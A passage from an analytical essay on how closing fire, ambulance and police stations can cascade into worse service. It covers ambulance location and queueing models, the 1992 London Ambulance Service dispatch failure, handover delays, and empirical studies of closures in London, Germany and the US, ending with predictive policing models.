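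The effects of the two causes can multiply. Suppose insurance raises the number of fires by 32%, and weaker service raises the chance that a fire destroys a building by 25%. Together they raise the number of destroyed buildings by 65%, which is eight percentage points more than the sum of the separate increases. Those eight points come from the two causes acting together, so there is no single correct figure for the share of the destruction that the cuts explain. Arson would also have kept fire companies busy in the districts where losing one would do the most harm.

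The cuts could also have made little difference to professional arson. One such arsonist, from Minneapolis, told the Senate that he had burned more than 100 buildings and that none was left standing. If fires like his destroyed a building however quickly crews arrived, slower or smaller crews would have mattered more in kitchen fires and small fires set by amateurs.

Kitchen fires would therefore make a good test. Landlords' insurance has little to do with how they start, but the fire service affects how far they spread. Researchers could compare the size of kitchen fires before and after each closure, both near the closed company and near similar companies that stayed open. If the fires grew larger only near the closed companies, weaker service would be the likely cause. If the number of deliberate fires rose by the same amount in both places, the increase would need another explanation,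 such as insurance. The 1977 sample of FAIR policies could help match neighbourhoods with similar coverage.

The comparison would have to allow for neighbouring companies covering the gap. It would also miss the effect of smaller crews, because the city reduced crew sizes everywhere.

No one appears to have published this test for the closures of 1972 to 1976. The fires in RAND's severity study all came before the cuts. Wolfe cites a 1976 study in *Fire Technology* of casualties and response distance. It found no increase in deaths per building fire, but its data covered 1967 to 1972, ending just as the cuts began.

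## Ambulance models and overload, 1971–2010s

The New York dispute concerns damage that spreads through buildings over years. In the faster kind of cascade, late crews stay busy for longer and so delay the next response. This kind is easier to study, and ambulance services offer the best evidence on it because their jobs are long and they record when each vehicle sets off, arrives and comes free. But the first models for placing ambulances left out the possibility that a vehicle would be busy.

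### Covering the map

In 1971 Toregas, Swain and colleagues (1971), in *The Location of Emergency Service Facilities*, looked for the fewest stations that would put every place within a set time or distance of one. Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the city puts a station at site *j* and 0 if it does not, and let *N*ᵢ be the set of sites close enough to serve place *i*. The set covering problem is then:

minimize Σ *x*ⱼ, subject to Σ *x*ⱼ (over the sites in *N*ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every place *i*

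Every place has to have a station nearby, whether 5,000 people live there or five, so the answer may be more stations than the city can afford. Three years later, Church and ReVelle, in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, fixed the number of stations at *P* and tried to cover as many people as possible. With *a*ᵢ people at place *i*, and *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if that place counts as covered, their problem is:

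maximize Σ *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, subject to Σ *x*ⱼ (over the sites in *N*ᵢ) ≥ *y*ᵢ for every place *i*, and Σ *x*ⱼ = *P*

In one of their test networks, with 55 places and 640 people, seven stations covered 633 people. A city that insisted on full coverage would have to pay for two more stations to reach the other seven people, five with the eighth station and two with the ninth. To avoid neglecting the people left uncovered, Church and ReVelle also offered a version that required everyone to live within a second, longer limit.

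Both models count a place as covered if a station is close enough, even when that station's only ambulance is out on a call. A second station that reaches the same streets adds nothing to the score, so a planner who uses these models to find savings will remove the backup first.

### Counting the busy ambulances

Richard Larson's hypercube model tracks which units are busy. *Hypercube Queuing Model for Facility Location and Redistricting in Urban Emergency Services* (Larson, 1973) gave methods for systems of up to 12 units, and a journal version followed in 1974. Each unit is either free or busy, so three units have eight possible combinations, which *Hypercube Queueing Model* represents as the corners of a cube. Each additional unit adds a dimension and doubles the number of combinations, so 12 units have 4,096.

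The user divides the city into small areas, gives each a call rate, and lists the order in which units should be sent there. A call makes a unit busy, which moves the system from one corner of the cube to another, and the end of a job moves it back. The program finds the share of time the system spends at each corner and uses those shares to calculate each unit's workload, the average travel times and how often units leave their own districts.

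Two neighbouring towns with one ambulance each are enough to show the idea. Each town has a call every two hours on average, a job takes an hour, and each ambulance covers for the other. If both are out, another service takes the call. The model gives these shares:

- both free, 40% of the time
- only the first busy, 20%
- only the second busy, 20%
- both busy, 20%

Two towns have one ambulance each, and each ambulance is busy 40% of the time. When one is out, the other takes its calls, so both are out more often than the 16% a planner would get by treating them as independent and multiplying 0.4 by 0.4. For a quarter of the calls answered, the ambulance comes from the other town.

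The basic hypercube model takes the average length of a job as an input and assumes that differences in travel time are small compared with the time spent at the scene. This assumption fits city police better than rural ambulances. A user can adjust the average after seeing the travel times and run the model again, but within a single run jobs do not get longer when ambulances become scarce.

*A Maximum Expected Covering Location Model* (Daskin, 1983) accounted for busy units in the covering problem more simply. It assumes that each ambulance is busy for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others. If *k* ambulances are close enough to a place, the chance that they are all busy is *p*ᵏ, so the chance that at least one can go is 1 − *p*ᵏ. The model places the ambulances to maximize the total of *a*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵏ) over all places. Backup ambulances therefore add to the total, by an amount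 that depends heavily on *p*.

| Ambulances within reach | Coverage at *p* = 0.3 | Added by the last one | Coverage at *p* = 0.7 | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.210 | 0.510 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.063 | 0.657 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.019 | 0.760 | 0.103 |

At a busy share of 0.3, the third ambulance covers about six calls in 100 that the first two can't, so removing it looks like an easy saving. If the true share is 0.7, it covers nearly 15. A planner who underestimates the busy share will therefore see spare ambulances as wasteful where they are most needed.

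The formula also understates the loss from a cut if *p* is held constant, because the remaining ambulances have to take on the extra work. Three ambulances that are each busy 30% of the time have 0.9 hours of work between them every hour. With only two, each is busy 45% of the time, and coverage falls from 97% to 80%, a loss nearly three times the 6.3 points in the table. If the three are each busy 70% of the time, the table gives 51% coverage after a cut to two, even though there are 2.1 hours of work every hour, more than two ambulances can do.

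A later paper, *The Maximal Expected Covering Location Problem*, used the hypercube model to relax three of Daskin's assumptions: that units are independent, that they are all equally busy, and that moving them does not change how busy they are. Averaging how busy ambulances are over the day causes a further error, as it can in the fire formulas. If ambulances are busy 10% of the time for 16 hours and 70% of the time for the other eight, the average is 30%. Three of them would all be out 11.5% of the time, but a calculation using the average gives 2.7%.

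Planners often chose simpler models anyway. New York's fire department, for example, relied on the siting model. Green and Kolesar recall that the more elegant work there mostly dealt with tactical problems that mattered less to senior chiefs.

### How overload feeds on itself

When fewer ambulances are free, the nearest one is farther away on average. The trip takes longer, so the ambulance stays busy longer and fewer are free for the next call.

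Consider a region 30 miles square where ambulances average 30 miles an hour. It has six calls an hour, and each takes an hour of work on top of the drive to the patient. With *x* ambulances free, the square root law puts the average drive at 0.5/√*x* hours. (*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) derives the same formula for taxis scattered at random.) As with fire companies, the average number busy is the call rate times the length of a job:

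busy ambulances = 6 × (1 + 0.5/√*x*) = 6 + 3/√*x*

In a steady state, the free and busy ambulances have to add up to the number on duty:

ambulances on duty = *x* + 6 + 3/√*x*

With 12 ambulances on duty, the solution has 4.6 free on average and a drive of 14 minutes. If the service removes two, 2.6 are free at first and the drive rises to nearly 19 minutes. The extra driving occupies about another half an ambulance, which leaves 2.1 free and lengthens the drive to more than 20 minutes. The process continues until 1.7 are free and the drive takes 23 minutes.

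The table compares this result with two simpler calculations. One assumes every ambulance is free. The other fixes the number of busy ambulances at 7.4, its value when 12 are on duty, much as the New York formulas held the work per alarm constant.

| Ambulances on duty | Drive if all are free (minutes) | Drive with 7.4 always busy (minutes) | Drive with the loop (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
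| 11 | 9.0 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 23.7 | No steady state |

A planner who assumes every ambulance is available expects each removal to add about half a minute, but the first adds more than two minutes and the second nearly seven. After the third, the equation has no solution, because the right-hand side never falls below 9.93 for any *x*. The threshold is therefore just under ten ambulances. A service that had already cut two and seen slower but stable responses could cross it with the next cut.

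The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The formula uses the average number of free ambulances, which is below Walker's recommended minimum of two when ten are on duty. Real calls also arrive in bunches. Under the standard queueing formula for random calls, using the job lengths above, about 9% of callers would find every ambulance busy with 12 on duty, 19% with 11 and 48% with ten. *Analytic queueing model for ambulance services* (2016) treats this saturation as the main thing to avoid and calculates the expected time before it happens.

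In the formula, the drive also grows without limit as *x* approaches zero, although the size of the region limits any real trip. If every ambulance is busy and each one that comes free goes to the caller who has waited longest, the average drive is about 31 minutes. Nine ambulances would then fall behind by only about two calls a day. Ten could clear a backlog, but six waiting calls would take them more than ten hours, compared with about three hours for 12 ambulances.

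Dispatchers can shorten trips by sending each ambulance to the nearest waiting patient instead. That might let nine ambulances keep up, but patients in remote places would wait longer. Services can also call in off-duty crews or get help from neighbouring services, and calls usually drop at night. An overload is therefore more likely to cause one terrible evening than a permanent collapse, unless the shortage occurs every day.

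### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Its control room ran on paper forms, which a conveyor belt carried to staff who chose an ambulance. Managers wanted a computer to make that choice for nearly every call. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), no other emergency service in Britain had tried to automate as much.

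For months the service used the new system with paper copies as a backup. Staff in each of three divisions could correct a vehicle's position or overrule the computer's choice. The software had not changed significantly when, at 7 a.m. on Monday, October 26, the service removed the paper, merged the divisions and told staff to use only the computer's proposals. It also moved the people who chose ambulances away from the radio operators.

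The system needed almost perfect information about where each vehicle was and whether it was free. But radio messages failed in black spots and at busy times, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or took a different vehicle. Early in the morning, errors were few enough for staff to cope. As incidents increased, the computer lost track of more vehicles, and staff in the new layout were less able to spot the mistakes.

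The computer then began to make poor assignments. It sent several vehicles to one incident, or failed to send the closest vehicle because its records did not show that vehicle as free. Calls that already had an ambulance went back on the waiting list if the crew's status signals had arrived in the wrong order. Fewer vehicles appeared to be available, so staff took longer to find one, and the software ran more slowly when the candidate vehicles were far away. While one member of staff tried to contact a vehicle, no one else could assign it.

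Each irregularity also produced an exception message, a warning that someone had to deal with. Unanswered warnings generated more warnings, and the growing queue slowed the computer. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the whole queue to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

Patients who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call takers, and the repeat calls tied them up. The average time to answer the phone peaked at about ten minutes. Crews arrived late to angry crowds and relatives, and the inquiry thought the crews' frustration may have led to more missed status signals, which would have made the computer's information even worse.

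On each of the two days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than its October average, although managers blamed unusually heavy demand. The inquiry found that call numbers were only 6% above average after adjusting for repeat calls, so the extra load came mostly from the delays.

The computer crash for which many people remember the episode came nine days later, shortly after 2 a.m. on November 4, when the system slowed and then froze. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and after three weeks none was left. The backup server did not take over because nobody had set it up to work with the temporary printers. Staff went back to paper, and at that hour the disruption was small.

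The crash came from an ordinary software fault that would have occurred however well the ambulances were running, and correcting the code would have prevented it. On October 26 and 27, the computer "did not fail in a technical sense", although software faults such as missed duplicate calls and frozen workstations contributed to the problems. The inquiry believed that most wrong assignments on those days came from bad information about vehicles rather than errors in the assignment routine.

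The best evidence for the feedback loop is that dispatch improved when staff regained control, even though the software stayed the same. On the afternoon of October 27, the service returned to the semi-manual method, which worked reasonably well until the crash. The comparison is imperfect because the service also added call takers, but both changes broke links in the loop.

Newspapers reported that patients had died because of the delays. The inquiry replied that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. That is a narrow test, and it leaves out patients who survived in a worse condition.

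### Waiting outside the hospital

Delays at hospitals can push an ambulance service towards the same overload as removing ambulances. In the 12-ambulance region, spending ten extra minutes at the hospital on each of six calls an hour takes up one ambulance's full time and raises the drive to the next patient from 14 minutes to 16. Twenty extra minutes per call raises the drive to 23 minutes, and with 30 extra minutes there is no steady state.

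Delays of that size are common. Tanveer, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Ambulance Ramping*, studied two million ambulance journeys to emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, between January 2020 and March 2024. The average time from reaching the hospital to moving the patient off the stretcher rose from 32 minutes in 2020 to 52 in 2022, although the number of journeys fell by 3.7%. Over the whole period, crews spent 1.49 million hours on handovers, or about 96 ten-hour shifts a day.

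The study's count of "lost" hours overstates the waste, because even a good handover takes some time. English services usually count only the time beyond 15 minutes, and by that measure at least two-thirds of Victoria's hours would still be lost. Part of the rise since 2020 is due to the low starting point, because lockdowns had emptied emergency departments that year.

Tanveer and colleagues found that handovers took longer when more ambulances had reached the same hospital in the previous hour, even when comparing the same time of day. But the number of ambulance calls explained only about 13% of the hour-to-hour variation in handover times. Beds, staffing and other patients must account for much of the rest. Sending ambulances to different hospitals could help only up to a point, because the ten hospitals with 58% of the lost hours also received 51% of the patients.

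The study did not measure whether handover delays led to slower responses. It cites earlier work that found they did, including one Victorian study of the 2020 lockdown. During that lockdown, calls fell but response times got worse, mainly because crews spent longer at hospitals.

The process has recently run in reverse in England. NHS Providers reports that the average handover in November 2025 took 30 minutes 11 seconds, over eight minutes less than a year before. The average response to category 2 calls, which include suspected strokes and heart attacks, took 32 minutes 46 seconds, almost ten minutes less. Other changes may have helped, but the loop would produce a fall in both. AACE's *National Ambulance Data Full Data to December 2025* (2026) shows half as many delays of more than an hour in December as a year earlier.

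Some regional ambulance services have had very bad months that national averages don't show. West Midlands crews lost 41,000 hours outside hospitals in October 2025, up from 31,000 in September, Ross (2025) reported in The Independent. Hello Rayo's *East Midlands Ambulance Service hit by record A&E handover delays in January* (2026) reports that the East Midlands service lost more than 19,500 hours that month and that its average wait rose to 41 minutes. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) puts the average response to life-threatening calls in July 2026 at exactly eight minutes, against England's main standard of seven, which the country last met in spring 2021.

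Handover delays hurt patients in the queue as well as those still waiting at home. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance handover delays* cites a clinical review which estimated that, of the people who waited over an hour for handover in January 2023, 30,000 may have come to additional harm, 3,000 of them severely. An ambulance service that judges itself only by response times would miss this harm, and could improve its figures by leaving patients in hospital corridors without proper care.

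### Moving idle ambulances by forecast

A service that cannot get its ambulances back sooner can try to position the free ones better. Calls follow patterns, such as more traffic injuries in some districts on Friday evenings, so a dispatcher can move idle ambulances towards where the next calls are likely. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) reviews rules of this kind going back to 2007, well before services began to use machine learning for dispatch.

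An early rule, by Andersson and Värbrand, gave each zone a preparedness score. The simplest version divides 1 by the travel time of each free ambulance nearby, adds the results, and divides the total by the zone's expected demand. A zone with a demand weight of 2 and free ambulances five and ten minutes away scores (1/5 + 1/10)/2, or 0.15. If the closer ambulance leaves, the score drops to 0.05. The most urgent patients still get the nearest ambulance. For others, the dispatcher may send one from slightly farther away if that avoids leaving a zone with very poor coverage.

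Near the threshold, even a small improvement in positioning could be valuable, because shorter drives free ambulances sooner, which shortens later drives too. If better positions cut the drive by 10% for any given number of free ambulances, the average drive in the ten-ambulance region would fall from 23 minutes to 18, a drop of about a fifth. With 12 ambulances, it would fall by about an eighth.

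But a forecast is unlikely to deliver the same 10% when so few ambulances are free. Guigues and colleagues compared a new preparedness rule with nine older policies in simulations based on two years of emergency calls in Rio de Janeiro. Their rule usually scored best on a measure that combines response time with whether the patient got the right kind of ambulance, and its response times were among the best. In the simulations where ambulances followed real streets, the exception was when there were few ambulances. The rule scores each station as if it worked alone, an assumption that fails when ambulances keep crossing the city to cover for each other. The researchers conclude that the main problem in that situation is the lack of ambulances, not the policy.

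These results come from simulations that leave out crews' fatigue and hunger. A standby point may be a parking space, without the places to eat and sleep that a station has. London's crews resented a system that sent the nearest vehicle regardless of its home station, because it drew them farther and farther into unfamiliar streets and left them a long drive back at the end of a shift. The inquiry listed crews ignoring the computer's instructions among the reasons the system lost track of ambulances. Using a forecast to move crews all day could cause the same resentment.

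## Measured effects of station closures, 2003–2025

Real closures include the effects of tired crews and unfamiliar streets, which simulations usually leave out. Since 2003, budget cuts have closed fire or police stations in New York, London, Oakland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and some Ohio communities have voted not to renew taxes for their fire service. The police closures have produced better evidence than the fire closures because crimes, unlike fire deaths, are common enough to compare from street to street.

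### New York's fast districts again

Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six New York fire companies in 2003, and in May 2011 the fire department listed 20 more for closure. Thomson, who had worked on performance measurement for the department, mapped all 26 against about 21,000 serious building fires from 2002 to 2010. Of the 26 companies, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Most were also in districts with short response times.

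The department based the 2011 list on the average response times of the first and second companies to arrive, the number of fires each company worked at in occupied buildings, and each company's total runs. Thomson argues that this repeats the mistake of the 1970s, when short response times made companies in busy districts look expendable. Three of the 20 companies were in one Brooklyn council district, where the first company took more than four minutes to reach 29% of serious fires, compared with 46% across the city. A planner who estimated the effect of each closure with the other two companies still open would have underestimated the effect of closing all three.

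The maps are weaker evidence that the department singled out busy areas. Fire companies cluster where fires are, so most companies on even a random list would probably have been in or beside those areas. Thomson does not report how many of the unlisted companies were also there.

The maps also don't show what happened after the 2003 closures. In 2008 Thomson obtained figures for insurance payouts for fire losses from 2002 to 2006, but nobody published them. The figures were borough totals, which would probably have been too coarse to reveal the effect of six closures.

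### Three seconds in London

In 2014 the London Fire Brigade closed ten stations and cut 552 firefighter jobs as part of an effort to save almost £29 million. The Open Data Institute had forecast that the average response time would rise by three seconds, from 5 minutes 34 seconds to 5 minutes 37 seconds. But the average would rise by the same amount if one call in 20 took a minute longer and the rest stayed the same.

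Taylor (2015), in *Spatial Modelling of Emergency Service Response Times*, looked for the places that such an average hides. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients survive. For each home fire, the model estimates how likely the first engine is to arrive in the next moment, given that none has arrived yet:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*Xβ* + *Y*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the pattern common to the whole city. *X* covers the time of day and the density of fire stations in the wider area, and *β* measures their effects. *Y* represents whatever else makes responses faster or slower in a particular place. The model estimates *Y* for squares 500 metres across and assumes that nearby squares have similar values.

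Local differences in response time were large. On the 2014 estimates, a square one standard deviation slower than usual would have a median response about 27% longer. A usual median of five minutes would become about 6 minutes 20 seconds, missing the brigade's six-minute target. These differences fade over a few hundred metres, so a borough-wide average can hide them.

The 2015 paper found worrying delays around eight of the ten closed stations, the exceptions being Bow and Clerkenwell. The following year, Taylor's *London's burning* compared 2014 and 2015 with the two years before the closures. In some of the areas where responses had slowed, an engine reached only about half of calls within six minutes. The brigade was also still adjusting. In 2014, engines from Old Kent Road mostly went to fires east of the station, but by 2015 they were responding in all directions again, as in 2013.

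The model's estimates suggest that response times were already slow in parts of London before the closures, although Taylor writes that there had been "no problem with response times at all". Local differences were about as large in 2012 and 2013 as after the closures. London had 5,769 home fires in 2014, or fewer than one per square, so each square's estimate depends heavily on the neighbouring squares. Taylor compared the years only in and around the area of the closures. Without the same comparison for the rest of London, it is hard to know how many squares would have slowed by chance.

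Even so, the delays are where one would expect after ten stations closed, and the Open Data Institute had also forecast larger effects near the closed stations. The three-second forecast may well have been right about the average.

### Deaths and damage

Taylor did not examine whether the slower responses led to more deaths, injuries or damage. That would require linking the brigade's records to those of hospitals and the ambulance service, and even then deaths would probably be too rare to reveal an effect. At the national rate for 2013–14, London's home fires would kill about 38 people a year. If one home fire in 20 was in an area where responses had slowed, those areas would have about two deaths a year. Doubling the risk there would add about two more, while the citywide total would typically vary by about six from year to year by chance. A study that found no increase in deaths would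 therefore not show that the closures were safe.

People have argued about closures from individual cases. In October 2015 an elderly man died in a fire on Camden Road in north London. A map of stations would have shown the road as covered, but the crews at Kentish Town, the nearest station, were at another large fire. According to the Fire Brigades Union's *ITV news report* (2015), the closure of a station the previous year may have led to his death. The union was campaigning against the cuts, and it is impossible to tell from one death what another crew would have achieved.

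Oakland closed two fire stations on January 6, 2025. Nine days later, a house less than a mile from one of them burned down after neighbours waited more than ten minutes for a crew, according to KQED's *When an Oakland Hills Home Caught Fire Near Closed Station* (2025). Nobody was hurt. A neighbour thought wind would have carried the fire to his own house, which is the most direct way for one emergency to cause another.

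Oakland's budget, rather than fire risk, largely determined when the stations closed. KQED reported that a stalled sale of the city's stake in a stadium triggered a contingency budget, and that the budget administrator chose $5.5 million of fire cuts from a list the council had approved. The firefighters' union said that people near the closed stations were waiting up to three times as long as usual. In March the council voted to reopen both stations by the end of June, along with a third that had been shut since 2022, according to Oakland North's *Oakland spares firehouses, but it will be months before closed stations reopen* (2025). The department handles about 80,000 calls a year, so it could easily check the union's figure, but a six-month closure is too short to measure any effect on deaths.

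Four months of data from Ross Valley, also in California, showed response delays after a station closure. According to Firehouse's *Responses in Ross Valley, CA, Delayed by Station Closure*, the official who presented the data would not draw a conclusion from so short a period.

A study of Dallas linked poor access to fire stations with injuries and deaths in home fires, according to Medical Xpress (2019). But it compared places at one point in time instead of following them through a closure, and one of the researchers cautioned that it did not establish a cause. Neighbourhoods far from a station may also have older houses or poorer residents.

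### House prices after a failed vote

House prices are easier to measure than deaths, and they should reflect any decline in fire protection that buyers expect. *Fire Protection Services and House Prices* (Brasington and Parent, 2023) compares places where a vote to renew a local fire service tax barely passed with places where it barely failed. This method, a regression discontinuity, relies on a community where 49% vote yes being much like one where 51% do, apart from the result.

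House values fell by at least 12% in the year after a community voted to cut fire funding, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Failure to pass fire levies can lower house values* (2024). The fall was temporary, but it was larger than the usual effect of crime or school quality on prices.

A 12% drop in house prices is far more than the extra fire damage could justify. If a $200,000 house has a one in 300 chance of a fire each year, and a weaker fire service adds $20,000 to the damage, the expected extra cost is about $67 a year. The price drop is $24,000, or more than 350 years of that cost. Higher insurance premiums and the danger to life would explain some of the difference. Buyers may also have overreacted to news of the vote and then forgotten about it, which is close to Brasington and Parent's explanation for the recovery.

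The recovery in house prices is evidence against a spreading decline in these communities, because prices should have kept falling if burned and neglected houses had been lowering the value of neighbouring houses. However, a failed tax vote does not necessarily close a station, and voters may approve the money later.

### Closing police stations but keeping the officers

London's Metropolitan Police cut its stations from 160 in 2008 to 45 in 2018, with most of the closures in 2013. The force had lost 29% of its budget, and it saved money on buildings and office staff. The number of front-line officers fell by only 1% between 2010 and 2016, and their patrol areas stayed the same.

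The average distance to the nearest station rose from 1.3 to 3 kilometres, so officers travelled farther when they went back to their station for meals, paperwork and every arrest. The median response time rose from 13 minutes to 19. Longer trips before and after each job leave fewer officers free, as they do with ambulances, but citywide figures cannot separate this effect from the others.

Facchetti (2025), in *Police Infrastructure, Police Performance, and Crime*, divided London into about 4,700 blocks of roughly 700 households each. The nearest police station closed for 2,039 of these blocks between 2011 and 2016. Facchetti used difference-in-differences to compare them with blocks whose nearest station stayed open. Violent crime had followed similar trends in both groups before the closures. Afterwards it was 9.4% higher in the blocks whose nearest station closed, or about three more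 assaults and murders per block each year. The gap appeared immediately and remained about three years later. It was widest near the closed stations and negligible more than about 1.65 kilometres from them.

The remaining stations had about 80% more officers each. Violent crime fell by about 15% in the half of the comparison blocks closest to these stations, relative to the half farther away.

These safer blocks are part of the comparison group, which complicates the main result. If violence falls near surviving stations, blocks that lost a station look worse by comparison even if nothing changed in them. Facchetti describes the result as robust to leaving out blocks near surviving stations, but the estimates shrink considerably. The table gives two versions of each estimate. One compares blocks that lost their station with the rest. The other uses the change in distance, scaled here to the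 average increase in the affected blocks, from 1.4 to 3 kilometres.

| Comparison blocks | Rise in violent crime, simple comparison | Rise in violent crime, based on distance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.9% | 3.1% |
| Leaving out those with a surviving station | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Also leaving out the fifth closest to a surviving station | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The first row differs from 9.4% because the 9.4% estimate also allows for changes affecting a whole borough in a given month. In the last row, the simple estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and the distance-based estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

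The raw figures also suggest that much of the measured gap comes from violent crime rising less near surviving stations than in the rest of London. Recorded violent crime per block rose by 13% where the nearest station closed, 9% near surviving stations and 16% in the blocks farther from surviving stations. The closures probably did some harm, but 9.4% looks like the upper end of the range.

Police also became less likely to clear a crime, which means identifying a suspect and charging, cautioning or otherwise holding that person to account. The chance fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, from about 17%. House prices fell by about 2%, or roughly £8,800 per home, where the nearest station closed. Facchetti estimates that residents lost between £1.50 and £3 in house value for every £5 the police saved. Prices fell mainly in poorer, high-crime blocks and where the old station stood abandoned.

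### Choosing different stations to close

To estimate the effect on the whole city, Facchetti built a model in which potential offenders choose whether to commit a crime and where. The chance of getting caught in a block depends on the distance *d* to the nearest station and the number of officers *P* based there:

*π* = *A* × *P*^*β* / *d*^*α*

*A* represents local conditions such as security cameras. Each block's share of the city's crime is proportional to (*r*/*π*)^*θ*, where *r* measures how attractive the block is to offenders and *θ* measures how readily offenders move between blocks. Crime therefore rises in blocks that are now farther from a station, and some of it moves there from blocks with better policing.

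The model predicts that the closures raised violent crime by about 2% across London. The change ranged from a fall of 0.3% in one police division to a rise of nearly 14% in another.

That total depends on how much the busier surviving stations reduce crime in the model. There, 80% more officers at a station are estimated to reduce nearby crime by only about 0.4%, compared with the 15% in the direct comparison. Adding up the direct estimates instead gives about 6,100 more violent offences a year in the blocks that lost a station and about 5,700 fewer in those near surviving stations, so the two would almost cancel out. The total also depends on how readily people switch between crime and legal work, a number Facchetti takes from a study of Bogotá's bus network.

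Facchetti used the model to compare closing different stations while keeping the number of closures in each police division the same. Closing stations at random would have raised violent crime by an average of 4.3% across 500 draws. Closing the set of stations that made crime least rewarding for offenders would have reduced it by 1.4%.

Under that best plan, the average distance to a station would have been 1.9 kilometres, about 1.2 kilometres less than under the actual closures but still more than before them. But the plan is designed to make crime as unrewarding as possible, so it favours keeping stations near the blocks that attract the most offenders, and each remaining station would still have gained officers.

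The predicted fall of 1.4% is probably too large. Facchetti used the same model to find the best plan and to score it, so any error that makes a set of closures look good also makes that set more likely to be chosen. The police also couldn't have made these estimates in 2013, because the estimates rely on data from after the closures. Using one model for both steps does not bias the comparison between the actual and random closures, which suggests that the force chose better than chance but could have spread its remaining stations more evenly.

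### Small towns in Germany

Baden-Württemberg had 579 local police stations in 2003, many with fewer than four officers. The state began closing stations in 2004, and 365 were left by 2011. The number of officers hardly changed. Officers from closed stations moved to a larger one nearby and usually kept patrolling their old towns.

Blesse and Diegmann (2022), in *The place-based effects of police stations on crime*, matched 166 municipalities that lost their only station with 166 that had similar populations and job markets. Car theft rose by about 20% and home burglary by about 13%. Total theft, robbery, bicycle and moped theft, and burglary of businesses did not change. The study left out most violent crime because those stations did not investigate it.

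The average municipality had about three car thefts and 12 home burglaries a year, so the increases amount to only about two extra crimes a year. The estimated increase in car thefts varied with the method, from about 6% in a broader comparison without matching to 29% when measured as crimes per resident. The burglary estimates varied less, from 11% to 21%.

Blesse and Diegmann think the closures made thieves less afraid of getting caught. The share of crimes for which police found a suspect did not change, so the actual risk may have been the same. Burglary rose mainly where the closed station had been in a residential area, while car theft rose most where the police had been good at finding suspects. Patrols may also have changed. Officers said they still spent about half their time in their old towns, but the researchers had no patrol records to show whether this had changed since the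 closures.

In the German study, Blesse and Diegmann also looked for effects on neighbouring towns, using comparison towns in Hesse at least 60 kilometres from the border. Car theft rose in the municipalities next to those that had lost a station, but burglary showed no clear increase. The car theft result is the best evidence of spillover in any of these studies, but it is not very strong. More than half of the affected municipalities had at least one neighbour that had also lost a station, so some of the increase in neighbouring municipalities may have come from their own closures. The effect also disappeared when the researchers widened the area they counted as the neighbourhood.

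### Has the harm grown by itself?

A spreading decline should get worse each year. In the invented example based on Wallace's equation, the extra damage grows about eightfold between the first year and the fourth. Neither police study found growth like that. After the closures, violent crime in London jumped and then stayed higher, while car theft and burglary in Germany soon rose and stayed up for about six years. Both patterns look like direct harm from a lasting loss of service. Much slower growth could still have gone unnoticed, particularly in London, where the study covers only about three years.

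The evidence on fires is weaker because no study tracked individual buildings over time. Home fires in London fell from about 6,500 a year in 2012 and 2013 to 5,769 in 2014, so there was no immediate surge after the ten closures. In New York, Thomson's graph of 20 years of incidents shows a fairly stable number of fires, with no surge after 2003. But citywide counts could miss the decline of a few streets, and none of the fire studies recorded whether burned homes stayed empty or where their tenants went. The cuts were also much smaller than those of the 1970s, so they are a poor test of what would happen in a city close to the threshold.

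London's abandoned police stations come closest to the contagion the Wallaces described. Violent crime rose and house prices fell mainly around closed stations that nobody had redeveloped or reused. The empty buildings might have harmed their surroundings, or buyers might have avoided buildings in areas already in decline. Facchetti did not test whether the lower prices led to more neglect and then more crime, which a cascade would require. In Germany, only 3% of the closed stations stood vacant, and what happened to the building made no difference to crime.

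The closures may also have affected the crime figures themselves. Recorded thefts fell by about 7% in the London blocks that lost their nearest station, although more people in London were telling a national crime survey that they had been victims. People living farther from a station also seem to have reported fewer minor crimes, but most of the survey estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. If the police had assigned officers according to recorded crime, they might have moved them away from the neighbourhoods that had just lost their stations. The force kept its patrol areas unchanged, so the study could not measure the effect of reassigning officers this way.

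## Police patrols guided by their own data, 2011–2026

London's police kept their patrol areas after the station closures, but since 2011 some other forces have used software that predicts where crimes will happen from past crime records and sends patrols there. Some of those records come from the patrols, so each forecast can affect the data used for the next one.

### From crime records to patrol boxes

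The best-known system is PredPol. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the model behind it, which comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block. The expected crime rate in box *n* at time *t* is:

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)), adding up over all earlier crimes in the box

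- μₙ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past year of crime records.
- *t*ᵢ is the time of an earlier crime.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
- ω is the speed at which that effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of six burglaries a year, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is more than two and a half times the background rate. A month later, it is only 9% above the background rate.

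θ works like the threshold for contagion in buildings. While it is below one, each burst of crime dies out. It is also hard to measure for the same reason. A broken street light could lead to four burglaries in a fortnight without any of them causing the next.

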